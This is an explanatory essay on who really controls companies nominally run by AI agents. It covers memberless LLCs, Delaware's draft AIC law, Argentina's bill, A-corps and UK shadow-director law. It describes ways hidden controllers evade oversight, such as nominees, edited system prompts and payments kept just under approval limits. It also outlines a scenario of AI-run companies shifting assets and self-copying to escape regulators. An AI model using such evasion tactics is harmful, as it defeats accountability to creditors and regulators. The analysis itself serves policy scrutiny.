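# Who Really Controls a Company Nominally Run by an AI

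## What it means for an AI to run a company, and how people can steer it

A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. But someone has to make its decisions, and for most of the history of company law that was a human. Since 2014, several firms have announced that software sits on their board or runs part of their business, and legal scholars have worked out ways to put software entirely in charge of a company. Today that software is usually an AI agent, a program built on an AI model that pursues goals by taking actions, such as signing contracts or paying suppliers, without a person approving each step.

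People have long hidden their control of companies behind other people's names, and an AI manager gives them another way to hide it. A hidden controller is a person who steers a company but appears in none of its public records as doing so. When an AI manages the company, that person can tell a court or an auditor that the machine decided, and this will sometimes be true. Checking the claim first requires knowing who should make the decisions in an ordinary company and how people can steer an AI.

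### Who decides in an ordinary company

Shareholders own a company and directors run it. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes shareholders as "residual owners", who have a claim on whatever remains after creditors are paid and who delegate the day-to-day running to the directors. In return, the directors owe the company duties, above all a duty to act in its best interests. The limited liability company, or LLC, is an American form with looser rules. Its owners, called members, may manage the business themselves or leave it to managers, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets most of the other rules.

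Limited liability means that a company's owners do not normally have to pay its debts. If a firm collapses owing a supplier $2 million, a shareholder who put in $10,000 loses only that amount, and the supplier may lose nearly all of what it is owed. Attention then turns to whoever made the decisions, because directors face risks that owners do not. A court can order a director who broke a duty to compensate the company, and can ban that director from holding office again.

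Criminal law also looks for the people who decide. Bar and Bench's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?* explains that Indian courts convict a company by finding guilty intent in the humans who form its "directing mind and will" and treating that intent as the company's own. Lawyers call this attribution, which means counting one actor's conduct, knowledge or intent as another's. An AI manager has no savings to claim against and cannot go to prison, and according to the article it has no mind whose intent a court could attribute to anyone.

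### Countries that require a human director

Under section 155 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, every company must have at least one director who is a natural person, meaning a human being. A private company needs only that one director, while a public company needs two. According to the official note to section 155, any legal person, including another company, may fill the remaining seats. Parliament passed a stricter rule in 2015, section 156A, under which every director must be a natural person and any other appointment is void. Ministers have so far brought that rule into force only "for specified purposes", and a law firm's guide, Burness Paull's *Appointing and resigning company directors*, confirms that companies may still be directors, so the Bar and Bench article is premature in treating the rule as settled law. An AI cannot be a director under either rule because it is not a legal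 person.

Australia and India go further and require every director to be human. Section 201B(1) of Australia's Corporations Act 2001, as published by AustLII, allows only "an individual who is at least 18" to become a director. According to ACC's *Directors' Duties in Australia* (2025), a proprietary company needs at least one director, who must ordinarily live in Australia, and a public company needs at least three, two of whom must ordinarily live there. Each director must consent in writing. According to the Income Tax Department's *Company to have Board of Directors* (2013), every Indian company must have a board "consisting of individuals as directors", with at least three in a public company, two in a private company and one in a One Person Company. At least one director must also meet a residence test of 182 days in India.

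All of these rules concern appointment. A human director who signs whatever an AI agent puts forward still holds the office validly, and the register lists only the director, not the agent or anyone steering it. The director does take a risk, because Australian directors breach their duty if they act blindly at another person's direction, as the Chief Justice of New South Wales notes in the lecture *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026). But a claim against the director does not reveal who gave the directions.

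Bell also concluded that an AI cannot be a shadow director, the legal term for a person whose directions a board is accustomed to following. The Australian definition covers only persons, which includes companies but not chatbots. Any shadow director behind an AI must therefore be a human being or a company.

### The LLC route

American LLC statutes leave more room. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested that an LLC with no members could serve as the legal shell for software that does business on its own account. Five years later Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, laid the method out in four steps:

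1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as a software system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the machines and intellectual property that the software needs.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves an LLC without members and an agreement that gives legal effect to the software's decisions.

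The last step is disputed. Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main opponent on the point, argues that an LLC without members stops being an LLC, because New York's statute defines one as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition is not an operative rule, and that the same statute elsewhere allows an LLC with no members to continue in some cases. LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), also finds the memberless LLC questionable, but accepts a workaround in which the founder sets up two LLCs, makes each the sole member of the other, and leaves both.

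Bayern also describes a method that keeps a company's members but makes them "powerless figureheads". A founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any new decision, and pay 20 of them a little more to always vote no. Nobody could then get the 990 votes needed to change anything, so the software's decisions would stand. One state that allows such arrangements may be enough, because American states leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where its founders organised it. Bayern (2019) concludes on an Oxford law blog that autonomous entities are "already out of the bag".

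LoPucki extended the argument to ordinary corporations. Delaware requires a corporation to have a board of directors only by default, and the company's founding certificate can override that requirement. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation with a certificate that abolished the board and gave management to an LLC, and Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter. This is limited evidence that the arrangement is valid, because accepting a filing is not a legal ruling, and a court might disagree if a creditor complained.

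LoPucki calls a company controlled by software an "algorithmic entity". For LoPucki, an algorithm controls an entity only if it makes the entity's decisions without human participation. A human may have created the algorithm, but must no longer be able to modify it. LoPucki says the founder can set the algorithm's objectives before launch, and one of the examples is an entity that pays its surplus funds to the founder. Under this definition, such a company would have no human controller, even though it would be doing what its founder designed it to do, for the founder's profit.

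Bayern describes the opposite arrangement, in which the founder stays on as the only member. By default, that founder can rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the gains. The two arrangements may look the same from outside because operating agreements are private. Bayern points out that the people behind an agreement could revise it before a court saw it, or name a false member.

Newer proposals try to tie AI-run companies to an identifiable person. Arbel et al. (2026) propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run, so that people can trace each AI action to a human owner. Draft bills in Delaware and Argentina would create AI-run companies by statute. A named owner helps creditors, but may not be the one controlling the company.

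### What AIs "in charge" have held in law

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, announced that an algorithm named VITAL had joined its board. Accounts of its powers conflict. Bana and Julka (2026) write in *The rise of AI board members* that VITAL earned voting rights on investment decisions. Bell states that VITAL was never a validly appointed (de jure) director and could observe but not vote. Bell's account is more likely to be correct because it rests on a company-law scholar's study of the case, while Bana and Julka cite a 2017 news report. Yet the firm's managing partner said the firm would make no investment without VITAL's approval. If so, VITAL had something close to a veto, but only because the people making the decisions chose to defer to it.

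The AI system Aiden Insight started in a more modest role. In early 2024, International Holding Company, a large listed group in Abu Dhabi, appointed it as a non-voting board observer to analyse data and assess risks. An observer can inform the directors' decisions but can't make decisions for the company. Bana and Julka report that Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further in 2025 and made an AI an independent board member with a vote.

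In July 2026, the startup Skyfall AI announced that it would buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million, let its AI run most of it, and aim to double revenue in six months. The plan gives the AI work to do but leaves the company's formal offices unchanged. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that the AI would take over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, while humans would sign the acquisition documents, set up the banking and file the taxes. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) adds that human involvement would shrink gradually. Legally, such an AI is a tool that the company uses, whatever its job title. Skyfall would own the business and could replace the AI at any time.

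A title is poor evidence of who makes the decisions, whether the holder is a person or a program. VITAL apparently had little legal authority despite its board seat, and Skyfall's AI would have wide authority without one.

### The levers on an AI agent

The humans who keep control of Skyfall's banking would have some power over its AI, however much of the daily work the AI did. There are many such levers, and people can use them in three ways. Ongoing instruction means directing the AI repeatedly while the company operates. Design control means fixing the AI's goals, training, instructions or data beforehand, then giving no further directions. Reserve power means being able to override, replace or switch off the AI, where that ability affects how the AI or the company behaves even if nobody ever uses it. The table gives an example of each lever and the way of steering it illustrates. A system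 prompt, listed in the table, is the set of standing instructions an operator gives an AI model, usually out of sight of those who deal with it.

| Lever | Example | Way of steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of model | The founder tries two models and picks the one that takes bigger risks | Design control |
| Training | An engineer trains the model on one trader's past orders until it copies that trader's habits | Design control |
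| System prompt | A standing line tells the agent to prefer a certain supplier | Design control |
| Data supplied | Each morning someone removes rival suppliers' quotes from the agent's price list | Ongoing instruction |
| Tools and spending limits | The agent can place orders but cannot open a bank account or spend over $200,000 a week | Design control |
| Approvals | A person accepts or refuses each large payment as it comes up | Ongoing instruction |
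| Account credentials | Someone holds the master password to the firm's bank account and could lock the agent out | Reserve power |
| Off switch | Someone can shut down the server on which the agent runs | Reserve power |

Most of these levers can be different kinds of control depending on how they are used. A system prompt that its author wrote once and left alone is design control. If the author rewrites it every Monday, it is ongoing instruction, and if the author could rewrite it but never has, it is reserve power. An investigator who discovers that somebody has editing rights therefore needs the edit history to tell which kind of control that person has. Reserve power may leave no history, in which case the access right is the only evidence of it.

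Someone can also influence a company without controlling it. The developer of a widely used model trained it, and a bank may cap a customer's daily payments, but neither runs the customer's business. Bell distinguishes an open AI system, for which the provider supplies the data and algorithms, from a closed one, which the company using it can configure. With a closed system, more of the influence belongs to people inside the company, or to whoever set the system up for it.

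Design control is the hardest of the three to hold anyone responsible for. LoPucki gives the example of a founder who sets a general goal, such as maximising financial return, and leaves the method to the algorithm. If the algorithm later arranges a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended it, a problem known in the literature as the "accountability gap". The Bar and Bench article argues, by contrast, that Indian law already reaches whoever configured or deployed an AI whose output a board habitually acts on, because the statute covers anyone whose "advice, directions or instructions" the board follows. That wording fits a person who keeps sending directions, but it is a stretch to apply it to someone who configured the system two years ago and has not been in touch since.

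### The trading firm and R

An invented company makes it possible to compare legal and technical tests on the same facts. An AI agent manages a trading firm that buys and resells electronic components. The agent finds suppliers, agrees prices and pays invoices. The firm's owner of record is an LLC, whose public face is a nominee, a person who holds a position on someone else's behalf. The nominee receives an annual fee and, where local law requires a human director, also fills that role and signs what the agent prepares. R appears in no public record but wrote the agent's goals, can edit its system prompt, must approve any payment above $50,000, and receives monthly "consulting fees" from the firm.

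R can steer in all three ways, and a real hidden controller might well want all three. Each variant below leaves R only one of them and keeps the LLC, the nominee and the fees the same.

In the instruction variant, an outside contractor wrote the agent's goals, which are ordinary. R edits the system prompt most mornings to tell the agent which suppliers to use and what to offer them. R also approves or rejects each payment above $50,000 on the day it comes up.

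In the design variant, R wrote the firm's goals, including a lasting preference for one supplier in which R has an interest, before the firm opened. R then gave up the right to edit the prompt or approve payments, and has sent the agent nothing since. The consulting fees keep arriving because the goals provide for them.

In the reserve variant, the contractor again wrote the goals, and R has never edited the prompt or refused a payment. But R can still do both, and the $50,000 rule remains in force. The agent's instructions include that rule, and the agent keeps every order below the limit, so R has never received a request for approval.

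## Delaware's and Argentina's bills for companies run by AI

LoPucki's and Bayern's methods for putting software in charge of companies rely on statutes written for human managers. Delaware and Argentina have since drafted laws that would explicitly allow it. Delaware's draft is especially important because the state is the legal home of nearly 2.3 million businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

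The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a draft of 2 June 2026 with two main parts. Chapter 80 sets up a regulatory sandbox, a temporary programme in which selected firms may test a product under state supervision, with exemptions from some of the usual rules. Chapter 81 creates the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. It is subject to chapter 80, so an AIC could exist only inside the sandbox. Sections numbered in the 8000s cover the sandbox, and those beginning with 81 cover the company.

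### The names on record

Section 81-102 defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". An AIC may have only one owner, called the member, and its manager is the AI agent that the member has designated.

The sandbox rules prevent a human from being the member of an AIC, although Chapter 81 on its own would allow it. Section 8005 admits only entities organised under Delaware law, section 8001 excludes individuals from the definition of "entity", and each successful applicant must become the sole member of its AIC. Any human owner must therefore own the AIC through at least one other company. An AIC may not own another AIC, but the draft does not limit the number of ordinary companies in the ownership chain above the member.

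The public document is the certificate of formation. Under section 81-201, it lists the company's name, purpose, member, registered office and registered agent (a local firm that accepts legal papers on the company's behalf), and states that an AI agent manages the business. The section forbids any other information, so a founder could not use the certificate to name the human in charge. The state or the registered agent does receive other human names.

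| Person | Where the name must appear | Who can see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The member, a Delaware entity | Certificate of formation, and a notice to each trading partner | Anyone |
| The member representative, a human who acts for the member | The registered agent's files | The registered agent and state officials |
| The point of contact, a human who deals with the sandbox's officials | The sandbox application | State officials |
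| Someone who instructs the AI agent but is not the member | Nowhere | Nobody |

The application form also covers the criminal convictions and past investigations of the applicant's "key personnel". The draft does not define that term, and an outside consultant could argue that it does not include them. The committee that admits applicants may ask for more, including who owns the member and who writes the agent's instructions. But no rule requires it to, and it normally has only 30 days to decide. Federal law requires certain businesses to report who owns them, but the draft adds no such requirement.

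The public would not see most of what the committee learned, because Section 8011 puts the records it receives outside Delaware's freedom of information law. Quinn considers this exemption the proposal's main transparency problem. Officials could still share the records with other agencies, foreign regulators and a grand jury that subpoenas them.

A change of owner could also be missing from the public record. If the member sells its interest in the AIC, it must sell all of it and amend the certificate to name the buyer, and any other transfer is void. But if the member is an LLC, someone can buy the LLC instead, and the certificate would still correctly name the LLC as the member.

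### Changing the agent and keeping the records

An AIC's operating agreement must summarise "the structure, abilities, and training of the AI agent". Under section 81-205(c) the member may change any of these without amending the agreement, as long as the summary remains correct. The agreement for a trading firm might describe a language model, trained on purchasing records, that can order components and pay invoices. The member could replace that model with one that takes greater risks, and the description would still be correct.

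The list of things to summarise does not include goals or standing instructions. A new line in an agent's system prompt could make it start favouring one supplier without changing its structure, abilities or training. No one has to file the operating agreement with the state either, so a clause telling the agent to follow a particular outsider's advice would not be public.

The draft relies on record-keeping to make up for some of this. Sections 81-301(c) and 81-404 require the manager and the member, respectively, to document every action they take in a signed record. Anyone who is neither manager nor member has no such duty. In the sandbox, though, a "record" includes everything an AI agent receives as input or creates as output. The participant must keep its test records for at least two years after leaving the programme and show them to the sandbox's administrator on request.

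This logging requirement is the draft's most useful provision for finding a hidden controller, because any instruction to the agent is an input. Its value depends on whether the logs are complete and accurate, and whether an official decides to read them. The draft allows the committee to require periodic reports but leaves their content to later rules. An input log may also show only the text of an instruction and the account that sent it, which might belong to the nominee.

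### What the law would presume about the agent

Suppose the trading firm's agent sells a batch of chips even though test results in its files show that they are counterfeit. In an ordinary fraud case, the buyer would look for a human in the company who knew. Section 81-103 would remove that need by presuming that the agent and the AIC both knew any fact that the agent possesses, retains or "can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. That last phrase covers facts the agent could have worked out but didn't, so a company with a more capable model would be presumed to know more.

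The law would also presume that the agent intended each of its acts, along with the consequences that an ordinarily prudent human would have foreseen. This presumption mentions only the agent, but section 81-301 makes the manager a legal agent of the company, so a court could attribute the intent to the AIC in the usual way. This directly addresses the difficulty in Indian law, where prosecutors must find the "directing mind and will" of a company among its humans.

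Neither presumption applies to any human, so the buyer of the chips would have an easier case against the AIC but not against whoever told the agent to sell them. The presumptions may even have a drawback, because a court that can presume the agent's intent has less reason to ask where the agent's goals came from.

### The owner's shield

Two arguments commonly help a creditor hold a company's owner liable. The first is that the company was the owner's agent, acting on the owner's behalf and under the owner's control, so the owner is liable for what it did. The second is that the company was a mere "instrumentality", completely controlled by the owner, so a court should ignore the legal separation between them. Both arguments depend on evidence about who was really in control.

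Section 81-303(c) blocks both arguments against the member if the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time. The company must be able to continue operating and pay its debts as they fall due. It must also meet two conditions tied to a minimum sum that the Secretary of State would set. If the minimum were $500,000 and the AIC owed $2 million, it would need more than $2.5 million in assets, including at least $500,000 in cash or near-cash. The member must top up the capital whenever it runs short, and a creditor may enforce that duty.

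Whatever the AIC's capital, the member remains liable if it used the AIC for fraud or for a "willful violation of law". The draft defines that phrase to include even a person who only should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. The member is also liable if it let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, fell outside the stated purpose. Under section 81-302, being a member does not excuse a person's own wrongdoing under other laws.

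John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a lawyer and the bill's principal drafter, told the local news site Spotlight Delaware that the shield is "like any limited liability company". That is a fair description of the basic rule, but section 81-303(c) goes further by making evidence of the member's control largely irrelevant as long as the money is there. Even a creditor who defeated the shield would reach only the member, which in the sandbox is an entity and probably has limited liability of its own.

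### R's trading firm under the Delaware draft

R's firm could apply to the sandbox with little restructuring. The LLC would become the member, and the nominee would become its representative. The agent could trade only with other entities, because section 8007 limits tests to "counterparties", a term defined to exclude individuals, but a dealer in electronic components could work within that limit. The Delaware General Assembly draft does not mention an undisclosed outsider who instructs the agent, and whether its general provisions apply to R depends on how R exercises control.

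The state has the strongest grounds for a challenge in the instruction variant, in which R rewrites the prompt most mornings and rules on each large payment. Software that gets new orders every day does not obviously act "without routine human supervision or intervention", so it may not count as an AI agent. If it doesn't, a creditor, the Attorney General or the Secretary of State could ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve the company for having had no AI agent for 30 days. The certificate's statement that an AI agent manages the business would also be false.

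The draft comes closest to making R personally liable in its provision on false certificates. Under section 81-112, someone who loses money by relying on a false filing may recover it from the person who signed, and also from anyone who "caused another to sign". That would cover R if R had the nominee sign, but the claimant must show that R knew the statement was false when it was filed. If R began sending instructions only in the third month, the certificate was true when filed, and the duty to correct it later falls on the member. R could also argue that a daily list of suppliers is an ordinary business input, like a price feed, rather than an intervention, and the draft does not define "routine".

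In the design variant, R wrote the goals before the firm opened and has been silent since. The draft's definition helps R, because an AIC is supposed to have an agent that carries out predetermined goals without supervision. An inspector might find the lasting preference for R's supplier, since the agent receives its standing instructions as input, but nobody has to record who wrote those instructions.

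Records of the monthly consulting fees may be the best evidence in this variant. The fees also show a gap in the protection for creditors. An AIC may not make a distribution that would leave it short of capital, but the draft defines a distribution as a transfer to the member. R is not the member, so the limit does not apply to R's fees. Only the member could sue on the company's behalf to recover excessive fees, and the member is the LLC fronted by the nominee.

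The reserve variant leaves R with an unused veto over payments above $50,000. The draft itself requires a different reserve power. Each applicant must swear that it has the technical ability to terminate its agent, in case the state ends the test early. Evidence that somebody can switch off the agent would therefore exist for every AIC and would not distinguish R's. The payment rule is more useful evidence because it is recorded in the agent's instructions, and an inspector might notice that the firm's orders keep falling just below the limit.

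A claimant who found R could ask a court to consider agency and instrumentality arguments that it would have to reject against a well-funded LLC. Section 81-303 shields only the member, and section 81-105 keeps the general principles of law and equity in force for everything the draft does not cover. R is therefore more legally exposed than the member, but safer in practice as long as nobody knows R exists. The draft gives creditors no right to inspect the records, so they would have to persuade an official to look or seek the records through a lawsuit.

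California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, rules out one defence that R might offer. As Markovic (2026) notes in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue that the AI caused the harm on its own. This would help a claimant sue someone who wrote an agent's goals years ago, but only after identifying that person by other means.

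### Arguments over the Delaware plan

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) makes the fullest public case for the bill. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the scheme. They assume that AI agents will do business whether or not legislators approve, and that a ban would fail. They argue that if the law gives an agent its own company, people it harms have a party to sue and a fund to claim against, and the agent's conduct becomes "visible, traceable, and accountable". Otherwise, they argue, the activity would move offshore to anonymous systems that no court can reach.

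Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state committee that studied the plan, made a similar argument at a June meeting. According to Spotlight Delaware, he pointed to Morgan Stanley, which was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms, and said that no party was clearly accountable when such dealings went wrong.

The claim that there would be a party to sue is sound. A supplier that now deals with an unidentified AI agent would instead deal with a named company that has minimum capital and a registered agent, and would have a court in which to sue it. "Traceable" is true in a narrower sense, because an act can be traced to the AIC and then to its member, but not necessarily to the person whose wishes the AI agent carries out.

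The sandbox may collect its best evidence about the people least likely to need investigating, because the draft would not forbid the older LLC methods. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez recall Nay's earlier argument that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company now. An owner with nothing to hide might accept years of inspectable records in return for a stronger shield, but a hidden controller could form an ordinary LLC with a private operating agreement and keep no such records.

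Critics have focused on the liability shield and the plan's sponsors. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on 26 October 2026 to request documents about the plan. According to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), an AI-written French digest of an Ars Technica report, Comer argued that the new company form would help human owners escape liability for reckless or harmful acts by their AI. He also feared that little-known interests were using state AI initiatives to win rules that shut out competitors.

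Comer is partly right about liability. An owner who deploys an agent and barely supervises it would be safer under section 81-303 than under ordinary agency law. But Delaware's criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply in full, and the "should have known" standard would cover some of the recklessness that worries Comer. The more serious problem for a creditor is that all of these exceptions apply to the member, which may be an LLC with few assets.

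The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that the official who would run the scheme and the founder of the firm helping to build it wrote the case for it together. Under the draft, that official, the Secretary of State, would both administer the sandbox and chair its committee. A participant suspended by the administrator would appeal to that same committee, with no judicial review afterwards under the state's Administrative Procedures Act. The state would also collect an annual tax of $1,000 per AIC, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a successful new entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". This does not show that the sandbox's officials would be lax, but they would have little financial reason to deter applicants by asking who stands behind them.

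On 19 November 2026, Quinn described the bill as a draft not yet introduced in the General Assembly. Representative Cyndie Romer, a member of the sandbox subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that legislators would not consider it until next year. Markovic writes that it has cleared "a legislative subcommittee", which probably refers to the same group. Because the bill imposes a tax, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. If it passes, it will take effect within six months and expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extend it. No single test may last longer than 24 months.

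### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's provision is a small part of a bill to rewrite the country's companies law, which the executive sent to Congress on 29 May 2026. The law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* summarises the bill. A company could do all its business through algorithms or AI agents, without employees, but would have to put the word "Automated" in its name. Trading partners could learn from this label, as from the "AIC" that Delaware would require, that software is acting, but not on whose behalf.

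Other parts of the reform would make hidden control easier, whatever their purpose. Any type of company could have a single member, and a single-member company could own another one, so a founder could build a chain of them. Shareholder agreements would bind the company once it had notice of them. A company could leave its purpose undefined and carry on any lawful activity, while an AIC that acts outside its stated purpose risks dissolution and exposes its member. The bill would also stop public registries and enforcement authorities from issuing resolutions that restrict the new law or add conditions to it. A registrar might therefore lack the power to demand the name of the person instructing an automated company's agent.

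But as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, the Argentine bill requires a human legal representative, who acts for the company, and a human promoter, who sets it up and has unlimited liability. This means the promoter's own savings and property are at stake if the company cannot pay its debts. The bill is far stricter on this point than the Delaware draft, which does not require any human to put personal wealth behind an AIC.

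Unlimited liability does more than a register entry to discourage stand-ins. A nominee who lends a name for an annual fee takes a modest risk if only the company owes its debts, but could be ruined if the nominee is liable for them too. R would have to pay the nominee much more or find someone with no savings to lose. Using a penniless promoter would defeat the rule, because creditors would still collect nothing. The rule also does not reduce R's control. In each of the three variants, the promoter could have founded the company and the representative could sign its papers while the agent kept following R's instructions, goals or payment limit.

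### Bans on AI personhood and the demand for a human in control

While Delaware has drafted rules for AI-run companies, at least four other American states prohibit AI personhood, according to Markovic. In those states, an AI system cannot hold rights and duties in its own name. Such a ban may have little effect on an AI-run company, because the company is the legal person and the AI only manages it. Delaware's draft makes the same distinction. It counts the agent as a "person" only where its rules refer to the manager, and it gives the AIC the power to sue and carry on business. A state with a ban would also have to decide how to treat AI-run companies formed in other states.

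That loophole is one of the main concerns of *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), a working paper against granting personhood to AI. Erik Hoel is at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre is at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Hoel's summary of the paper, *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), singles out the Delaware proposal as shortsighted. Hoel argues that companies have acquired many person-like rights over several centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and that an AI running a company would gain the use of them all.

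Hoel and Aguirre call such a company a machine corporation, or M-corp. Markovic describes their scenario, in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator moves against one, the group files court challenges, shifts its assets to sister companies and forms new ones to hold them. An M-corp would risk a fine or dissolution at worst, whereas a human-run competitor also has to consider that somebody could go to prison. Prosecutors would also have trouble proving intent, because the evidence would be in logs of the AI's reasoning, which could run to millions or billions of documents.

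Delaware's presumptions would ease the problem of intent, at least in a claim against the company, but they would not replace the missing human. Hoel and Aguirre's main remedy is to require any company formed or doing business in a jurisdiction to have an identifiable human who holds real control and answers for its conduct. They also propose a national registry that gives each AI agent an identifier linking it to a human supervisor. They would ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm. They also suggest that international anti-money-laundering standards could cut M-corps off from the banks.

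The proposal is aimed at companies that have no human in control, whereas R's firm only appears to have none. The two would look alike from outside, and in either case the quickest way to comply would be to hire somebody to fill the post. Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. This is a central weakness of the plan, because officials can check a passport to confirm that a human is identifiable, but to establish "real control" they must find out who instructs the agent, who wrote its goals and who could overrule it. If they could do that reliably, they could find R without the registry.

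The rule could still help if officials tested it. They might ask R's nominee to change the agent's supplier or stop a payment while they watched. If the nominee lacked the password or had to phone someone first, that would show that someone else had control. But in the design variant, R has given up every password, and the nominee might hold them all. The nominee would then pass the test, and the next day the agent would go back to favouring R's supplier unless someone had rewritten its goals.

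### A-corps and the certificate

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and colleagues accept companies run by AI and try to make them identifiable. Two of the three, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, have argued elsewhere that giving AIs some rights could make humans safer, so they disagree with Hoel and Aguirre about AI personhood. The paper starts from the problem that an AI agent can copy itself, split into a swarm and disappear when the task is done. After an accident, it may therefore be unclear which AI acted, let alone for whom.

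They separate two problems. "Thin" identity means connecting each action of an AI to a human, much as banks must know their customers. "Thick" identity means telling AI agents apart as lasting actors with goals of their own, so that the law can aim penalties at the right one. Their algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is meant to provide both, and it works through a digital certificate unique to each company:

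1. An identifiable human owns the A-corp and gives the certificate to an AI manager.
2. The manager uses it to sign contracts, borrow money or spend the company's assets, and can pass limited permissions down to other AIs.
3. The law treats an action without the certificate as no action of the company at all.
4. When something goes wrong, investigators trace the certificate to the A-corp and the A-corp to its owner, who may be responsible if the owner could reasonably have averted the harm.

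Thick identity is supposed to emerge from self-interest. An A-corp holds the money and computing power that its AIs need for their goals, so its managers have reason to share permissions only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly lose their resources and disappear. Those that survive should behave as coherent actors, and should respond to fines because a fine sets back their goals.

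An A-corp gives an investigator a better starting point than an AIC. Its owner must be an identifiable human, whereas the sandbox would put an entity in that position, and the A-corp's certificate would mark every valid act as the company's own. In the invented firm, however, an investigator who followed the certificate would reach whichever human R had found to act as owner. Arbel and colleagues say the law must connect AIs' actions to "the humans most able to control them", but their mechanism connects those actions to the humans who own the company, and R has arranged for these to be different people.

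The manager's self-interest would not reveal R's control either. In the design variant, R wrote the manager's goals, including the preference for R's supplier. A manager that shared permissions only with like-minded AIs would protect that preference, and the firm would look like the stable, coherent actor that the theory predicts. The certificate has a further limit in the instruction variant, because it proves only that someone with the right credentials approved a payment. If R kept a copy of the credentials, a payment R sent by hand would carry the same certificate as one the agent chose to make.

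## Shadow directors: Secretary of State v Deverell

A certificate or register entry identifies whoever agreed to be named. British company law has a separate rule for the person whom a board actually obeys. According to Moore, in *Obligations in the Shade*, Parliament introduced it in 1917 because it feared that foreigners could take control of British companies in wartime, using dummy directors to keep their own names off the official list. The 1917 Act extended the reporting rules to these hidden people. The term "shadow director" dates only from 1980, and today the register of directors does not have to name one. The rule now matters mostly after a company has failed, when a liquidator or regulator tries to find out who controlled it.

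### The definition

Section 251 of the *Companies Act 2006* defines a shadow director as a person "in accordance with whose directions or instructions" the company's directors "are accustomed to act". A claimant must therefore prove that the person gave directions or instructions and that the directors habitually followed them. The person need not own shares, hold a job at the company or have signed anything.

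The section makes an exception for advice given "in a professional capacity". An adviser does not become a shadow director just because the directors act on such advice, so a company's solicitor is normally safe. Ministers who give guidance and people using statutory powers have similar protection. But each exception applies only if the protected advice is the sole reason for treating the person as a shadow director. An accountant who also chose the company's suppliers could not rely on the exception for those choices.

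Under a further exception, a parent company does not owe a subsidiary the general duties of a director merely because the subsidiary's board habitually follows its directions. This could protect the LLC that owns R's trading firm, but it would not protect R, because the exception covers only a "body corporate".

### How much control is enough

Millett J set a high standard for proving shadow directorship in *Re Hydrodam (Corby) Ltd* (1994). A claimant had to identify the company's directors, then show that the defendant directed them how to act, that they did as directed, and that they were accustomed to doing so. Vistra's *The Deverell case* quotes the judgment as also requiring a pattern in which the board "did not exercise any discretion or judgement of its own". In another case that year, Harman J described the shadow director as a "puppet master". On this reading, a hidden controller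 might avoid being classed as a shadow director by choosing directors who asked questions and occasionally refused a request.

The Court of Appeal rejected that reading in 2000, when it allowed an appeal by the Secretary of State for Trade and Industry. The Secretary of State had asked the courts to disqualify John Deverell and Peter Hopkins from acting as directors, arguing that they had been shadow directors. The trial judge, Judge Cooke, had looked for a board that did what it was told and used no substantial judgement of its own.

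*Instant Access Properties Limited v Rosser* (Morgan, 2018), a later High Court judgment, sets out Morritt LJ's conclusions from the leading judgment in *Deverell*. In his view, the law is aimed at anyone, apart from professional advisers, who has "real influence" over how a company is run. The influence does not have to cover everything the company does, although the law firm CMS reads *Deverell* as requiring it to cover essential matters such as financial decisions. The board does not have to be subservient either, but evidence that the directors had surrendered their judgement would be enough to prove that someone was a shadow director.

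Morritt LJ also said that a court decides objectively, from all the evidence, whether a communication was a direction or instruction. Neither the sender nor the recipient needs to have understood it as an order. Non-professional advice can count too, so calling it "advice" does not settle the matter. In many cases, he said, it is enough to prove "the communication and its consequence". Shadow directors need not hide their influence, so an owner living abroad who openly sends orders to a local board can be one.

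A published summary of the case, *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another* (the spelling varies), also records that if directors usually followed someone's advice, it is irrelevant that they used their own discretion when no advice came. It adds that their obedience need not be "mechanical rather than considered".

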